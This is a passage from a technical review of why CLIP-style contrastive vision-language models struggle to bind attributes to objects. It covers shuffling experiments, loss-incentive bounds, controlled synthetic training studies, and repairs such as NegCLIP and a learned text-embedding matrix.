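Probes can read part of the pairing of attributes and objects even from image encoders with random weights, so CLIP's training didn't have to create all of that information. But training may do little to make CLIP use the pairing when it matches images with captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss rewards picking the right caption out of a batch, and a list of what is in the picture is usually enough for that.

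### Retrieval with shuffled words and patches

They tested how much retrieval depends on order, using 5,000 COCO images and 1,000 Flickr30k images. In some tests they shuffled the words of every caption. In others they cut every image into strips or squares and rearranged the pieces. They didn't retrain the models. The table shows how often CLIP ViT-B/32 ranked a right caption first for an image, and the right image first for a caption:

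| What is shuffled | COCO, caption | COCO, image | Flickr30k, caption | Flickr30k, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 30.1% | 78.4% | 59.1% |
| Nouns and adjectives | 42.0% | 24.4% | 69.0% | 50.1% |
| All other words | 41.5% | 24.8% | 67.8% | 49.3% |
| All words | 34.1% | 20.5% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| Image, four rows | 40.2% | 25.2% | 68.7% | 49.3% |
| Image, four columns | 41.0% | 25.6% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
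| Image, nine squares | 28.4% | 20.9% | 55.9% | 41.1% |

The losses are larger than "marginal," the researchers' word for them. On COCO, CLIP lost about a third of its correct first choices when all words were shuffled, and 44% when nine image squares were shuffled. BLIP was less sensitive to word order, dropping from 81.4% to 69.0% with all words shuffled. Still, CLIP's 34% accuracy is high for captions without grammar, since guessing would find a correct COCO caption about once in 5,000 tries.

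Only part of the drop in performance comes from missing information about who has what. Shuffling the nouns and adjectives breaks up phrases such as "blue ball", while shuffling only the other words often leaves them intact. Yet both shuffles lower CLIP's performance by almost the same amount, which suggests that much of the drop comes from odd wording. Similarly, cutting an image into nine squares slices through its objects as well as rearranging them.

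### From retrieval to training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then apply this result to training. CLIP has to find the right caption among thousands in each batch, which is the same task as retrieval. If a model can retrieve well without using order, it can also reach a low contrastive loss the same way, unless the data contain many images whose captions use similar words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call ignoring order a shortcut, a strategy that works on the training data but fails elsewhere.

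The experiment supports this inference only indirectly, because it tests how a model trained on normal captions performs on scrambled ones. The incentive to learn order depends on how much lower a model's loss can get when it uses order than when it doesn't. A model trained on scrambled captions from the start might do much better than 34%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tejankar and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. Replacing captions with bags of words during training did little harm to zero-shot classification in that study, though classification rarely requires order either.

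A control experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They continued training CLIP on COCO with the ordinary loss and no hard negatives. The share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first rose from 50% to 59%. Accuracy on swapped attributes rose only from 62% to 65%, and the rate at which CLIP chose the original COCO caption over shuffled versions fell from 46% to 36%. So the loss could reward better retrieval while CLIP became less sensitive to word order.

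### How much a swapped caption can cost

The size of the incentive can be estimated (worked here). Suppose a model can't tell a caption from its swapped twin, the caption with the same words but the attributes exchanged. Let $A$ be the exponential of the correct caption's score, and $B$ the sum of the exponentials for all other captions in the batch. If the twin is also in the batch, it adds another $A$ to the denominator of the softmax, and the loss for this image rises by

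$$\log\frac{2A+B}{A+B}\le\log 2\approx0.69$$

A model that binds perfectly can avoid this added loss by giving the twin a much lower score. Binding can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

Now suppose that the twin makes up one in ten million captions. This frequency is only an illustration. A batch of 32,768 pairs contains 32,767 other captions, so the twin appears in about 0.3% of the batches that contain the original. On average, binding then lowers the loss by at most

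$$32{,}767\times10^{-7}\times0.69\approx0.002\text{ nats}$$

For comparison, a model that guesses uniformly at random has a loss of $\log 32{,}768\approx10.4$. The text-to-image half of the loss gives the same figure, because the twin's own image is also in the batch.

At this frequency, a dataset of 400 million pairs would contain about 40 copies of the twin, so it would include examples of both arrangements, but the loss would rarely compare them directly. The gain is roughly proportional to the batch size and to the twin's frequency. Researchers have tested the effect of each by training models from scratch.

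Binding also helps to tell apart captions that aren't exact twins. Web captions often describe only part of a picture. Suppose the picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, but its caption is just "a red cube". If the embeddings are concept-level sums, "a blue cube" and "a red sphere" both tie with the correct caption. Such short captions are probably much more common than exact twins of long ones. If they made up one in 100,000 captions, binding could reduce the loss for this picture by about 0.2 nats, a hundred times as much as in the first example. The strength of the incentive therefore depends heavily on how people caption pictures.

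### A bound for any kind of model

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* proves a similar limit for a simplified loss that compares each correct caption with a single wrong one. The theorem takes any scoring model $S$ and constructs a version $\bar S$ that ignores pairing, by averaging the scores of all captions with the same words. It then bounds how much higher the loss $L$ becomes:

$$L(\bar S)-L(S)\le(\pi+\pi')\log2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

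$\pi$ is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, which is zero in ordinary training, and $\pi'$ is the chance that a random caption has the same words as the correct one. $\Delta$ is the smallest score gap between the correct caption and any caption with different words, and $R$ is the largest score difference between captions with the same words. The bound holds for any architecture, including models that process image and text together.

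The last term is small only if captions with different words are easy to reject. The paper argues that real text encoders meet this condition because they place swapped captions only about 0.24 apart. But CLIP divides its similarities by a temperature of about 0.01, so captions 0.24 apart can still differ in score by up to 24 (calculated here). The small distance alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the bound is tight. The condition can also fail when short captions describe only part of a picture.

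A second theorem covers a model with exactly reversed binding, which scores every caption as if its attributes had been exchanged. Apart from similar small terms, the reversal raises the loss by $\pi$ times the average gap between the correct and the swapped caption. Without deliberate swaps in training, the reversed model therefore has almost the same loss as the original. A model can thus train successfully and still score below 50% on a word-swap test.

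### The best possible model does bind

A small incentive isn't the same as none. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, set out a known result about which scores minimise CLIP's loss when data are unlimited and the scores can take any form. The best score for image $x$ and caption $t$ is

$$g^*(x,t)=\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}$$

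The best score for an image and a caption is their pointwise mutual information, the same measure that distributional models used for pairs of words. This is because the loss is lowest when the softmax gives each caption its true probability for the image. A common caption already appears in more batches, so its score doesn't have to be higher to reflect how common it is. The best score reflects only how much more likely the caption becomes once the image is known.

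For a caption $t$ and its swapped twin $t'$, the best scores differ by

$$g^*(x,t)-g^*(x,t')=\log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x\mid t')}$$

The frequencies of the two captions cancel (worked here), so the difference between their best scores is the same whether the swapped caption makes up one in a thousand captions or one in ten million. If a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere is 1,000 times as likely to appear with the correct caption as with the swapped one, the best scores differ by $\log1000\approx6.9$, or about 0.07 in cosine at a temperature of 0.01.

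This is consistent with the batch arithmetic. The ideal model binds even if twins are very rare, but a model that doesn't bind then has only a slightly higher loss. If a twin never occurs in the data, $p(x\mid t')$ is undefined and the loss doesn't determine the twin's score.

In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that there are "pseudo-optimal" text encoders that align captions with images as well as the true optimum does but give some captions and their swapped versions the same embedding. They argue that the training objective does not determine which kind of encoder a model will learn.

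Their result can agree with the formula above only for captions whose twins are missing from the data or appear with the same pictures (worked here). In those cases, the optimum allows the text encoder either to merge a caption with its twin or to keep them apart. If both captions occur in the data with different kinds of pictures, their best scores differ, and a text encoder that merges them can't produce those scores. In practice, a large dataset lacks the twins of many captions, so the problem that Chen and colleagues describe may be common.

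They also looked for such encoders in practice by measuring how well a classifier can separate the embeddings of correct captions from those of swapped ones. Their measure, the A-distance, usually runs from 0 for no separation to 2 for perfect separation. For swaps, it was 1.06 without hard-negative training and 1.91 with it. On the usual definition, 1.06 means the classifier was right about 76% of the time. This shows that ordinary training separates the captions less clearly, but not that it merges them.

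### Limited dimensions and early shortcuts

The formula for the best score assumes that a model can assign any score to any pair, but CLIP has to compute its scores from two separate vectors. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) proves that two separate encoders, given unlimited data and enough flexibility, can approximate any relationship between images and texts as closely as desired. A network that processes both together has no advantage in this respect.

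The number of dimensions does limit a given model. The scores form a table with a row for every image and a column for every caption. If the embeddings have $d$ dimensions, the table's rank, which is the number of independent patterns in it, is at most $d$, or $d+1$ with the constant in the formula. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), CLIP can't reproduce the optimum exactly if the ideal table has a rank above $d+1$, which is 513 for ViT-B/32.

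A model with too few dimensions has to approximate, and it will lower its loss most by keeping the patterns that help in the most batches. For the 115 adjectives and 245 nouns of MIT-States, separate directions for the words fit into 359 dimensions, but fully independent interaction terms would need another $114\times244=27{,}816$ (calculated here). Knowing that a picture contains something red helps to reject almost any caption about other things, but knowing that the cube is the red thing helps to reject only a few. A model without enough dimensions for both will probably drop the interaction terms first.

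But this competition may not be severe, because nearly perpendicular vectors can encode far more pairs than there are dimensions. The same survey describes a proof that, under idealised conditions, the embeddings with the lowest loss use only as many dimensions as they need to encode the information that images and captions share. This would explain why trained models often leave part of their vectors' capacity unused, and suggests that a shortage of dimensions isn't the main problem.

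The order in which a model learns things may matter more. A softmax loss lowers a wrong caption's score in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Early in training, all captions have similar probabilities, so any useful feature receives a strong signal. Separate concepts have an advantage at this stage because every red object helps train a direction for "red", but only red cubes help train one for "red cube". If "red" occurred equally often with each of 245 nouns, the model would see it 245 times as often as "red cube".

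Once the model has learned the concepts, it gives almost no probability to captions with different content, so they provide little training signal. A swapped twin would still get a probability of about one half and provide a strong signal, but in the example above, one appears in only one batch in 300. The model may therefore settle on a list of concepts long before it would learn to bind them. This explanation is plausible but unproved. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* leaves open which of the many solutions with nearly the same loss training will select.

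If the incentive depends on the data, more detailed captions should strengthen it. *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark that makes one controlled change to a scene at a time, gives weak evidence that they do. Models with separate encoders generally failed when the change swapped two objects' attributes. The exception was DreamLIP, which was trained on long, detailed captions and scored 18.6% when colours were swapped, compared with 52.4% when a colour was replaced. But if these figures require correct matching in both directions, as the benchmark's strict score does, random similarity scores would achieve 16.7%, and DreamLIP's result on swapped colours would be only very slightly better than chance.

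### What a captioning loss rewards

A model can also learn from image-caption pairs by writing the captions. Given an image $x$, it predicts each word $w_k$ from the words before it, and its loss is

$$-\sum_k\log p(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},x)$$

This loss rewards encoding the pairing much more directly (worked here). Suppose that the caption is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the model has encoded only that the picture contains red, blue, a cube and a sphere. After "a red", it has to divide its probability equally between "cube" and "sphere", which adds $\log2\approx0.69$ nats to the loss. It can fill in the second object by elimination, so this penalty applies only once per caption. But it applies to every caption of this kind, whether or not the batch also contains a swapped version. In the earlier example, the same missing information added an average of 0.002 nats to the contrastive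 loss, about 300 times less.

The advantage is smaller for ordinary combinations. If a picture shows a lemon and an aubergine, the words "a yellow" make "lemon" the likely next word. A captioning model can then avoid most of the penalty by learning which colours objects usually have.

In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), Tschannen and colleagues compared captioning models with CLIP-style models trained on a similar scale and with similar computing budgets. According to the survey *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023), the captioning models were generally worse at zero-shot classification, though the gap shrank as the models grew, and better at tasks that combine images and text. Tschannen's team also used the ARO benchmark, reasoning that a model of the joint probability of all words in a caption might be more sensitive to their order. They used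 the captioning model to compute the probability of each caption given the image, and picked the more probable one.

The objection to this method is that the probability of a caption also reflects how natural it sounds:

$$\log p(t\mid x)=\log p(t)+\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

The first term on the right doesn't involve the image. Text-only models already do well on ARO, so a captioning model's high score there is weak evidence that training with its loss made it bind.

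Subtracting the first term would correct for this and leave the pointwise mutual information, which is also the quantity that minimises CLIP's loss. After the correction, an ideal captioning model and an ideal CLIP would therefore agree on every swapped caption. Any difference between real models would have to come from how they learn, including how much each loss rises when the model ignores the pairing.

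Tests with arbitrary colours avoid the problem more simply, because no colour makes a caption more natural than another. On Auto-Comp's generated pictures, the generative models still handled colour swaps much better than the contrastive encoders, and language priors can't explain that gap. The training loss is one possible cause, but the generative models are also larger and process the image and the words together.

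## Models trained from scratch on controlled data

The estimates in the previous section suggest that how strongly the contrastive loss rewards binding depends on how people caption pictures. Testing this on CLIP itself would require rewriting the captions of hundreds of millions of images and retraining the model. Researchers have instead trained small models of the same design on artificial data, where they can change the captions while keeping the loss the same.

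### Digits with six attributes

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, built a dataset called MADMAN from handwritten digits. Each image is a black three-by-three grid containing one or two digits. A digit has one of seven colours and varies in thickness, swelling, fracture, size and rotation, which gives 504 attribute combinations for each of the ten digits. A typical caption is "small yellow 7 and large blue 4".

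The researchers could set four properties of the data:

- how often an image contains two digits
- how often the caption of such an image mentions both
- how many attributes the caption gives for each digit
- how often one digit is salient, which here means that it sits in the centre and the caption always mentions it first

To find realistic values, they annotated 100 image-caption pairs from Conceptual 12M, a collection of web images. About 95% of the images showed several objects, and the captions mentioned about 60% of the objects. Most objects had no attributes in the caption, so the realistic setting has an average of 0.57 attributes per object. About 90% of the images had objects that stood out. In the ideal setting, every image has two digits, neither of which stands out, and every caption mentions both digits, with an average of 3.5 attributes per digit.

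The test swaps one attribute between the two digits, so chance is 50%. It includes only images for which the model recognises that attribute on both digits, which means that failing to see a fracture doesn't count as failing to bind it. These are the accuracies in percent (averages over the six attributes calculated here):

| Data | Batch size | Dimensions | Colour | Rotation | Fracture | Average |
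|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| Realistic | 256 | 32 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Realistic | 16 | 256 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 94.7 | 92.4 | 61.9 | 82.8 |
| Ideal | 16 | 256 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 60.2 | 84.8 |
| Ideal | 256 | 256 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 99.1 |

With the same loss and the same small model, changing the data raised average accuracy from 52% to 83%. On realistic data, increasing only the batch size or only the embedding size had almost no effect. Increasing both raised accuracy on rotation to 74%, so the paper's final title fits the results better than its original title, *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why*.

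Batch size matters much more with ideal data, where the larger batches raised fracture from 60% to 98% at 256 dimensions. This agrees with the earlier estimate of the incentive. If almost no captions require checking which object has which attribute to rule them out, even a batch 16 times as large contains very few of them.

### Which property does the damage

Gurung and colleagues also started from the ideal data and changed one property at a time to its realistic value:

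| Change to the ideal data | Colour | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| 0.57 attributes per digit | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| A salient digit in 90% of images | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| Two digits in 95% of images | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Both digits in 60% of captions | 95.9 | 83.9 |
| All four | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Either few attributes per digit or a salient digit was enough to undo most of the binding. Few attributes have this effect because captions then rarely mention the colours of both digits. If captions mention all six attributes equally often and independently, both colours appear in about 34% of two-digit captions in the ideal setting, but in only about 1% with 0.57 attributes per digit (calculated here).

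Binding also declined when the average number of attributes rose above 3.5, probably because captions that long rarely share the same words, so a model can find the right one from a list of attributes without knowing which digit has which. With 1.8 attributes per digit and all other conditions ideal, the models bound rotation with 96% accuracy but colour with only 70%, although they recognised colours easily. Colour has more possible values than the other attributes, so a list of colours rules out more captions, and the models less often need to know which digit has which colour.

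Gurung and colleagues suspect that salience is a key obstacle on real data, because a model can lower its loss by representing mainly the central digit's attributes. Their design also allows another shortcut (worked here). The central digit always comes first in the caption, so a model with position-tagged vectors could match "first" with "centre". In training, it would then score the correct caption above the swapped one without binding attributes to digits, but it would fail on images with no central digit. Web captions probably follow a less strict order, so the experiment may overstate the harm from salience.

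Incomplete captions did no harm in this comparison, but in another, with 1.8 attributes per digit, binding improved as more captions mentioned both digits. This effect shrank with larger batches and embeddings. The realistic value of 60% may also be too high, because it is the average share of an image's objects that the caption mentions. If every image had two objects and every caption mentioned at least one, a 60% average would mean only 20% of captions mention both (calculated here).

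The same trends appeared on combinations the models had never seen in training, such as red and green zeros, so the models hadn't just memorised each coloured digit.

### Adding hard negatives to realistic data

Adding swapped captions to the batch, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did for NegCLIP, also strengthens the incentive. On realistic data, this raised colour binding from 50% to 77% and the average from 52% to 67%. Adding hard negative images as well brought the average to 69%. Gurung and colleagues conclude that hard negatives alone aren't enough, since training on ideal data gave 83% without them.

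That is correct for this experiment, but hard negatives still helped more than larger batches and embeddings combined. Their benefit was also limited because many realistic captions contain no attributes. If the caption is "7 and 4", exchanging the nouns gives "4 and 7", which is also true, so training penalises a correct caption (worked here). Hard negatives and richer captions probably help for the same reason: both make the loss compare captions that differ only in who has what.

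### Learning left and right

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) reports that ordinary contrastive training can also teach a model which object is on the left. Each image is a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects, and each object is represented by a number. In the main experiment, all two-object captions have the form "X is on the left of Y". Some objects appear only alone in training but appear in pairs in the test.

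With enough kinds of object in training, the models matched these new pairs with high accuracy. The loss rewards this because the training data often show the same pair in reverse order. In one typical setting, ten of the 2,200 images show the reverse of any given pair. A batch of 50 therefore contains 0.22 reversed captions on average, and distinguishing them can lower the loss by up to about 0.15 nats (calculated here). In the earlier web-scale example, the figure was 0.002.

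Adding more object types improved accuracy on new pairs, while adding more layouts of the same pairs had little effect. More object types make the exact reversal of any given pair rarer in a batch, so the improvement can't come from seeing more reversals. Variety seems to push the model towards a rule that works for any object.

Yamamoto and colleagues found part of that rule in a simplified, single-layer model. One of its attention heads, which control how parts of the input are combined, focused mostly on the right-hand object, whatever it was. When the researchers removed the interaction between object and position that caused this preference, the model was little better than chance at telling left from right. However, every caption names the left-hand object first, so position-tagged vectors are enough for this task, though not for coloured shapes listed in an arbitrary order.

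### Binding objects never seen in training

In the second half of *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues asked how many combinations a model must see before it can bind new ones. They trained pairs of transformers with about 20 million parameters each and 512-dimensional embeddings. One encoder receives a scene with one or two objects, and the other receives a query that names either a single concept, such as a colour, or a whole object. Both inputs are sequences of symbols, so the "vision" encoder doesn't process pictures.

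Each object has two or three concepts, and each concept has up to 50 possible values. The models were trained on scenes made from some of the possible objects and tested on scenes made entirely from the others. To pass, a model must score the objects in the scene above those produced by swapping concept values between them.

Recognising single concepts in new objects required little coverage. Binding them required much more:

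- With 400 possible objects, models needed to see about half of them.
- With 2,500 or more, binding began to generalise at about 30%.
- With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance at 30% to nearly perfect at 40%.

As the number of possible objects grows, the required share of them falls, but the required number rises from about 200 to 750 and then to between 37,500 and 50,000 (calculated here). Still, the models were trained on very few of the possible scenes. The 125,000 objects can form over 15 billion ordered pairs, and 50,000 training steps with 1,024 scenes each cover at most 0.3% of them.

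Much of the coverage seems to go into finding a rule, because a model that already had one would need less. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* gives an approximate formula for a code that multiplies a vector for the object type by a vector for the attribute. With $M$ object types, $K$ attributes and an average of $\rho$ training examples per combination, its accuracy on new combinations in a two-choice test is

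$$\frac12+\frac12\left(1-e^{-\rho K}\right)\left(1-e^{-\rho M}\right)$$

The two brackets are roughly the chances that the object type and the attribute have each appeared at least once. With 20 object types and 20 attributes, the formula gives 87% if a tenth of the combinations have one example each, and 98% if a fifth do (calculated for this report). The trained transformers needed about half of the 400 combinations.

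The below-chance scores at low coverage may have a similar cause to those in Lewis and colleagues' experiment, where the held-out combinations had appeared in training only as wrong answers. Uselis and colleagues included swapped objects as hard negatives in training. Swapping concepts between two training objects can produce a held-out combination, so unless the researchers excluded these swaps, training would have lowered the scores of held-out combinations. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* offers another explanation. Learned codes tend to score an object with one right concept and one wrong one as a partial match, which can make their errors on new combinations systematic.

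### How simple is the rule?

Uselis and colleagues suspect that CLIP's image and text encoders don't match because each combines concepts irregularly. If the encoders don't represent "red cube" and "blue cube" by a common rule, they have to be aligned separately for every combination, and nothing ensures that they match on new ones.

If a model follows a simple rule when it embeds scenes, a small network should be able to learn that rule and predict embeddings for new combinations. To test this, a small network is trained to predict the model's scene embedding from only the colour and shape labels of both objects, without the image or caption. It learns from scenes made of some objects and then predicts embeddings for scenes made of the others. Linear probes trained on the model's real embeddings check whether the predicted ones indicate the right concepts and the right objects.

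For pretrained models, the predictions contained the right concepts but rarely the right objects. These are the best scores on held-out objects, with two other prediction methods based on decision trees for comparison:

| Predictor | CLIP image, objects | DINOv2 image, objects | CLIP text, objects | Concepts, all three encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 17% | 10% | 21% | 97–100% |
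| XGBoost | 0% | 3% | 18% | 94–100% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% | 4% | 75–100% |

These scores are optimistic because the researchers used the test objects to choose the best network size and learning rate. For the models trained from scratch that generalised, even small networks predicted embeddings with the right objects in them.

The contrast is large, but the tests used different numbers of objects. CLEVR has 24 coloured shapes and PUG:SPARE has 96 coloured animals, while the models trained from scratch had between 400 and 125,000 objects. Even a simple rule may be hard to learn from a few dozen examples. A fairer test would limit the predictor to 96 objects for both kinds of model. CLIP's text encoder is a better comparison because its captions covered 400 objects, and it still scored only 21%.

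The predictor is also trained to minimise squared error, so mistakes in small interaction terms add little to its loss. In CLIP, concepts account for most of the variance, so a predictor could reproduce nearly all of an embedding and still miss the part that records the pairing. A low score shows that this kind of network didn't find a rule, but another kind might. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of complexity depends on the predictor.

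### Sums and products

They then asked what form the rule takes in models that generalise. Write $c_{ik}$ for the value of concept $k$ in object $i$, for example "red" for the colour of the first object. Each value has a vector $u$, and for products it also has a vector $v$ that depends on whether the object comes first or second. The symbol $\odot$ stands for component-by-component multiplication. The three candidates for a scene with two objects are:

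$$\text{Additive:}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}u_{k,c_{ik}}$$

$$\text{Per-object products:}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}u_{k,c_{ik}}+\sum_{i=1}^{2}v_{i,1,c_{i1}}\odot v_{i,2,c_{i2}}$$

$$\text{Global product:}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}u_{k,c_{ik}}+v_{1,1,c_{11}}\odot v_{1,2,c_{12}}\odot v_{2,1,c_{21}}\odot v_{2,2,c_{22}}$$

For a red cube followed by a blue sphere, the per-object form multiplies "red" by "cube" and "blue" by "sphere", then adds the two products. The global form multiplies all four together.

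All three forms predicted which concepts were present. The additive form failed to predict the objects, because no concept-level sum can predict them. Both product forms did much better on held-out objects, and the global product did best, especially when there were many possible objects.

The global product is an odd candidate for a binding rule. Without separate vectors for the first and second object, it would multiply the same four vectors for the swapped scene and get the same result. It also has no separate term for "red cube" that a query could match. One possible reason for its success is that it includes the per-object form as an approximation (worked here). If each component of the $v$ vectors is 1 plus a small number, the product is

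$$(1+\alpha)(1+\beta)(1+\gamma)(1+\delta)=1+\alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta+\alpha\beta+\gamma\delta+\dots$$

Here $\alpha\beta$ is the interaction of red with cube, and $\gamma\delta$ is the interaction of blue with sphere. The omitted terms include interactions between the two objects, which the per-object form can't express. The better fit is therefore good evidence that the models use some kind of multiplication, but not that they multiply all four concepts.

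Uselis and colleagues also fitted the global product to about 500 models with different training settings, using half of the possible objects. The global product best predicted the embeddings of the models that bound new objects best, although the correlation was somewhat weaker with 125,000 objects. Part of this correlation is expected, because no formula fitted to a model's embeddings can recover the pairing for new objects if the embeddings don't contain it. The comparison with the additive form is more informative, because it shows that adding one simple product is enough to make the objects in new scenes predictable.

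For pretrained CLIP and DINOv2, the global product recovered the concepts, but object recognition stayed near zero.

### How much of the change was in the data

Both studies achieved binding with separate encoders compared by cosine similarity, which is further evidence that this geometry doesn't make binding impossible. Gurung and colleagues test the loss more cleanly, because their ideal setting changes only the images and captions. Uselis and colleagues also changed the training task. Their queries often name a single object, so a model has to reject "blue cube" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, and they deliberately added such swapped objects as negatives. Their results show that separate encoders can learn a general rule for binding, but not that CLIP's usual training would produce one with enough coverage.

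The two studies also test different kinds of success. Gurung and colleagues mainly ask whether captions reward binding at all, and most of their tests use combinations that appeared in training. Uselis and colleagues ensure that training rewards binding and vary how many combinations it includes. Web captions could reward binding too little, and web data could also contain too few combinations for a model to learn a general rule.

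Neither study shows how far these results extend to photographs. Uselis and colleagues repeated their experiments with an encoder that received pixels, using images of coloured squares with coloured borders. The main findings held even when the squares were noisy and overlapped. But the images still had at most two objects, and a colour's appearance did not depend on the object, whereas in photographs "green" looks different on a house, an apple and a traffic light. Gurung and colleagues' digits vary more, but the vocabulary has only 33 symbols, compared with about 49,000 word pieces for CLIP.

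Larger scenes would also make the correct caption harder to tell from the swapped one. For a code that sums one product per object, *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* shows that the gap in cosine similarity between the two captions is about $2/k$ for $k$ objects. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the gap fell from 1.00 with two objects to 0.50 with four and 0.25 with eight. Nested descriptions, in which objects form groups and groups form larger groups, shrink the gap further. If each group has two members, every additional level halves it. With 512 dimensions, the gap stays above the paper's noise threshold for only two levels. Other codes might do better, but a model that can bind two objects side by side may still fail on a long sentence.

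## What attempts to repair CLIP show about the cause

CLIP could fail a word-swap test for three reasons. Information about who has what could be missing, because an encoder gives both arrangements nearly the same embedding. It could be misaligned, because both encoders record it but in directions that don't match. Or it could be unused, because it is in the separate vectors for patches and words, which the cosine score doesn't include.

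A repair can help distinguish the three possible causes if it changes only one part of the system. A matrix applied to a finished embedding can't restore missing information, so if it works, the encoders must have recorded which attribute belongs to which object. Retraining both encoders could work in all three cases, so its success is much weaker evidence about the cause.

### Training on swapped captions

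Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 for five passes through COCO with the hard negative captions and images described earlier. A program makes up to five altered versions of each caption by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases, and each pass uses one of them, chosen at random.

On ARO's attribute items, accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, but fine-tuning without hard negatives already reached 65%. On relations it rose from 59% to 81%, compared with 63% without hard negatives. The results for individual relations suggest that much of this second gain isn't binding:

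| Relation | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of | 54% | 70% | 75% |
| Behind | 56% | 34% | 29% |
| On | 52% | 58% | 86% |
| Under | 64% | 54% | 43% |
| Wearing | 47% | 88% | 99% |
| To the left of | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| To the right of | 49% | 50% | 50% |

"The man is in front of the house" and "the house is behind the man" describe the same scene, so a model that understands the relation should do well on both. NegCLIP got much better at "in front of" items and much worse at "behind" items. A preference for captions that name the foreground object first would explain this (worked here), because it favours the correct caption for "in front of" but the wrong one for "behind", "the man is behind the house". COCO captions probably tend to start with the main object, so swapping the nouns produces a wrong caption that starts with something else.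 X-VLM scored 66% on "in front of" and 82% on "behind", so the items don't force this trade-off.

The near-perfect score on "wearing" has a similar weakness, since a caption in which a shirt wears a person is implausible whatever the image shows. For left and right, where neither order of the nouns is more natural, NegCLIP still performs at chance. So its gains show that hard negatives change which captions the model scores higher, but not that the encoders previously lacked the pairing, or even that they now use it.

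### One matrix after the text encoder

Koishigarina and colleagues tested the misalignment explanation more directly. Their method, LABCLIP, keeps both encoders unchanged and multiplies the text embedding $t$ by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image embedding $x$:

$$s(x,t)=x\cdot At$$

The matrix starts as the identity, which gives CLIP's ordinary score. Training then adjusts it with the usual contrastive loss and one swapped caption per image. For ViT-L/14 the matrix has about 590,000 entries, while the full model has 428 million parameters.

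Word-swap accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on test scenes from CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR, and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. So for these scenes, the pairing was present but misaligned.

As expected, the cosine similarity between image and text probe weights on CLEVR rose from 0.20 to 0.75. This is not fully independent evidence, because a matrix that makes captions match their images will tend to bring the probes' directions together too. The modality gap results rule out a rival explanation, that closing the gap restored binding. The gap shrank on three datasets but grew slightly on CLEVR, where accuracy improved by 37 points.

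LABCLIP worked almost as well on rendered scenes without deliberately swapped captions, scoring 95% on CLEVR, 97% on PUG:SPAR and 90% on PUG:SPARE. This fits the earlier analysis of the loss, since the ordinary contrastive loss can align the pairing when swapped captions often appear in the same batch by chance. CLEVR has only about 154 training combinations of two coloured shapes, so a batch of 32 contains the swapped version of a given caption about 0.2 times on average (calculated here), compared with 0.003 times in the web-scale example, where the batch was a thousand times larger.

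### A general rule or a list of pairs?

These scores come from scenes in which every coloured shape also appeared in training, next to other objects. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained the matrix on the dataset of Lewis and colleagues, which keeps some coloured shapes out of training entirely. Accuracy on those held-out shapes was 1.29% with the matrix and 0.25% after fine-tuning all of CLIP. When the researchers reshuffled the dataset so that every coloured shape appeared in training, accuracy with the matrix rose to 94.3%.

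A 768-by-768 matrix can map up to 768 linearly independent vectors to any targets, which gives it enough freedom to align each pair separately (worked out here). CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes and PUG:SPARE has 96 coloured animals, so the matrix could be fitted to map "brown cube" correctly without capturing anything that applies to "brown sphere". If both encoders combined colours and shapes by matching rules, aligning some pairs should help align the others.

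The failure therefore fits Uselis and colleagues' view that CLIP combines concepts in a way too complex for its two encoders to share a rule. But 1.29% is far below the 20% expected from guessing, so training may also have taught the matrix to reject the held-out shapes, as it probably did with Lewis and colleagues' own models. A fairer test would also exclude the held-out shapes from the wrong captions.

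### The same matrix on photographs

Koishigarina and colleagues also trained the matrix on photographs and compared it with NegCLIP, using ViT-B/32 for both. CC3M is the Conceptual Captions collection.

| | ARO attributes | ARO relations | COCO order | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63% | 63% | 48% | 62% |
| NegCLIP | 71% | 81% | 86% | 75% |
| Matrix, trained on COCO | 69% | 82% | 81% | 74% |
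| Matrix, trained on CC3M | 68% | 78% | 73% | 68% |
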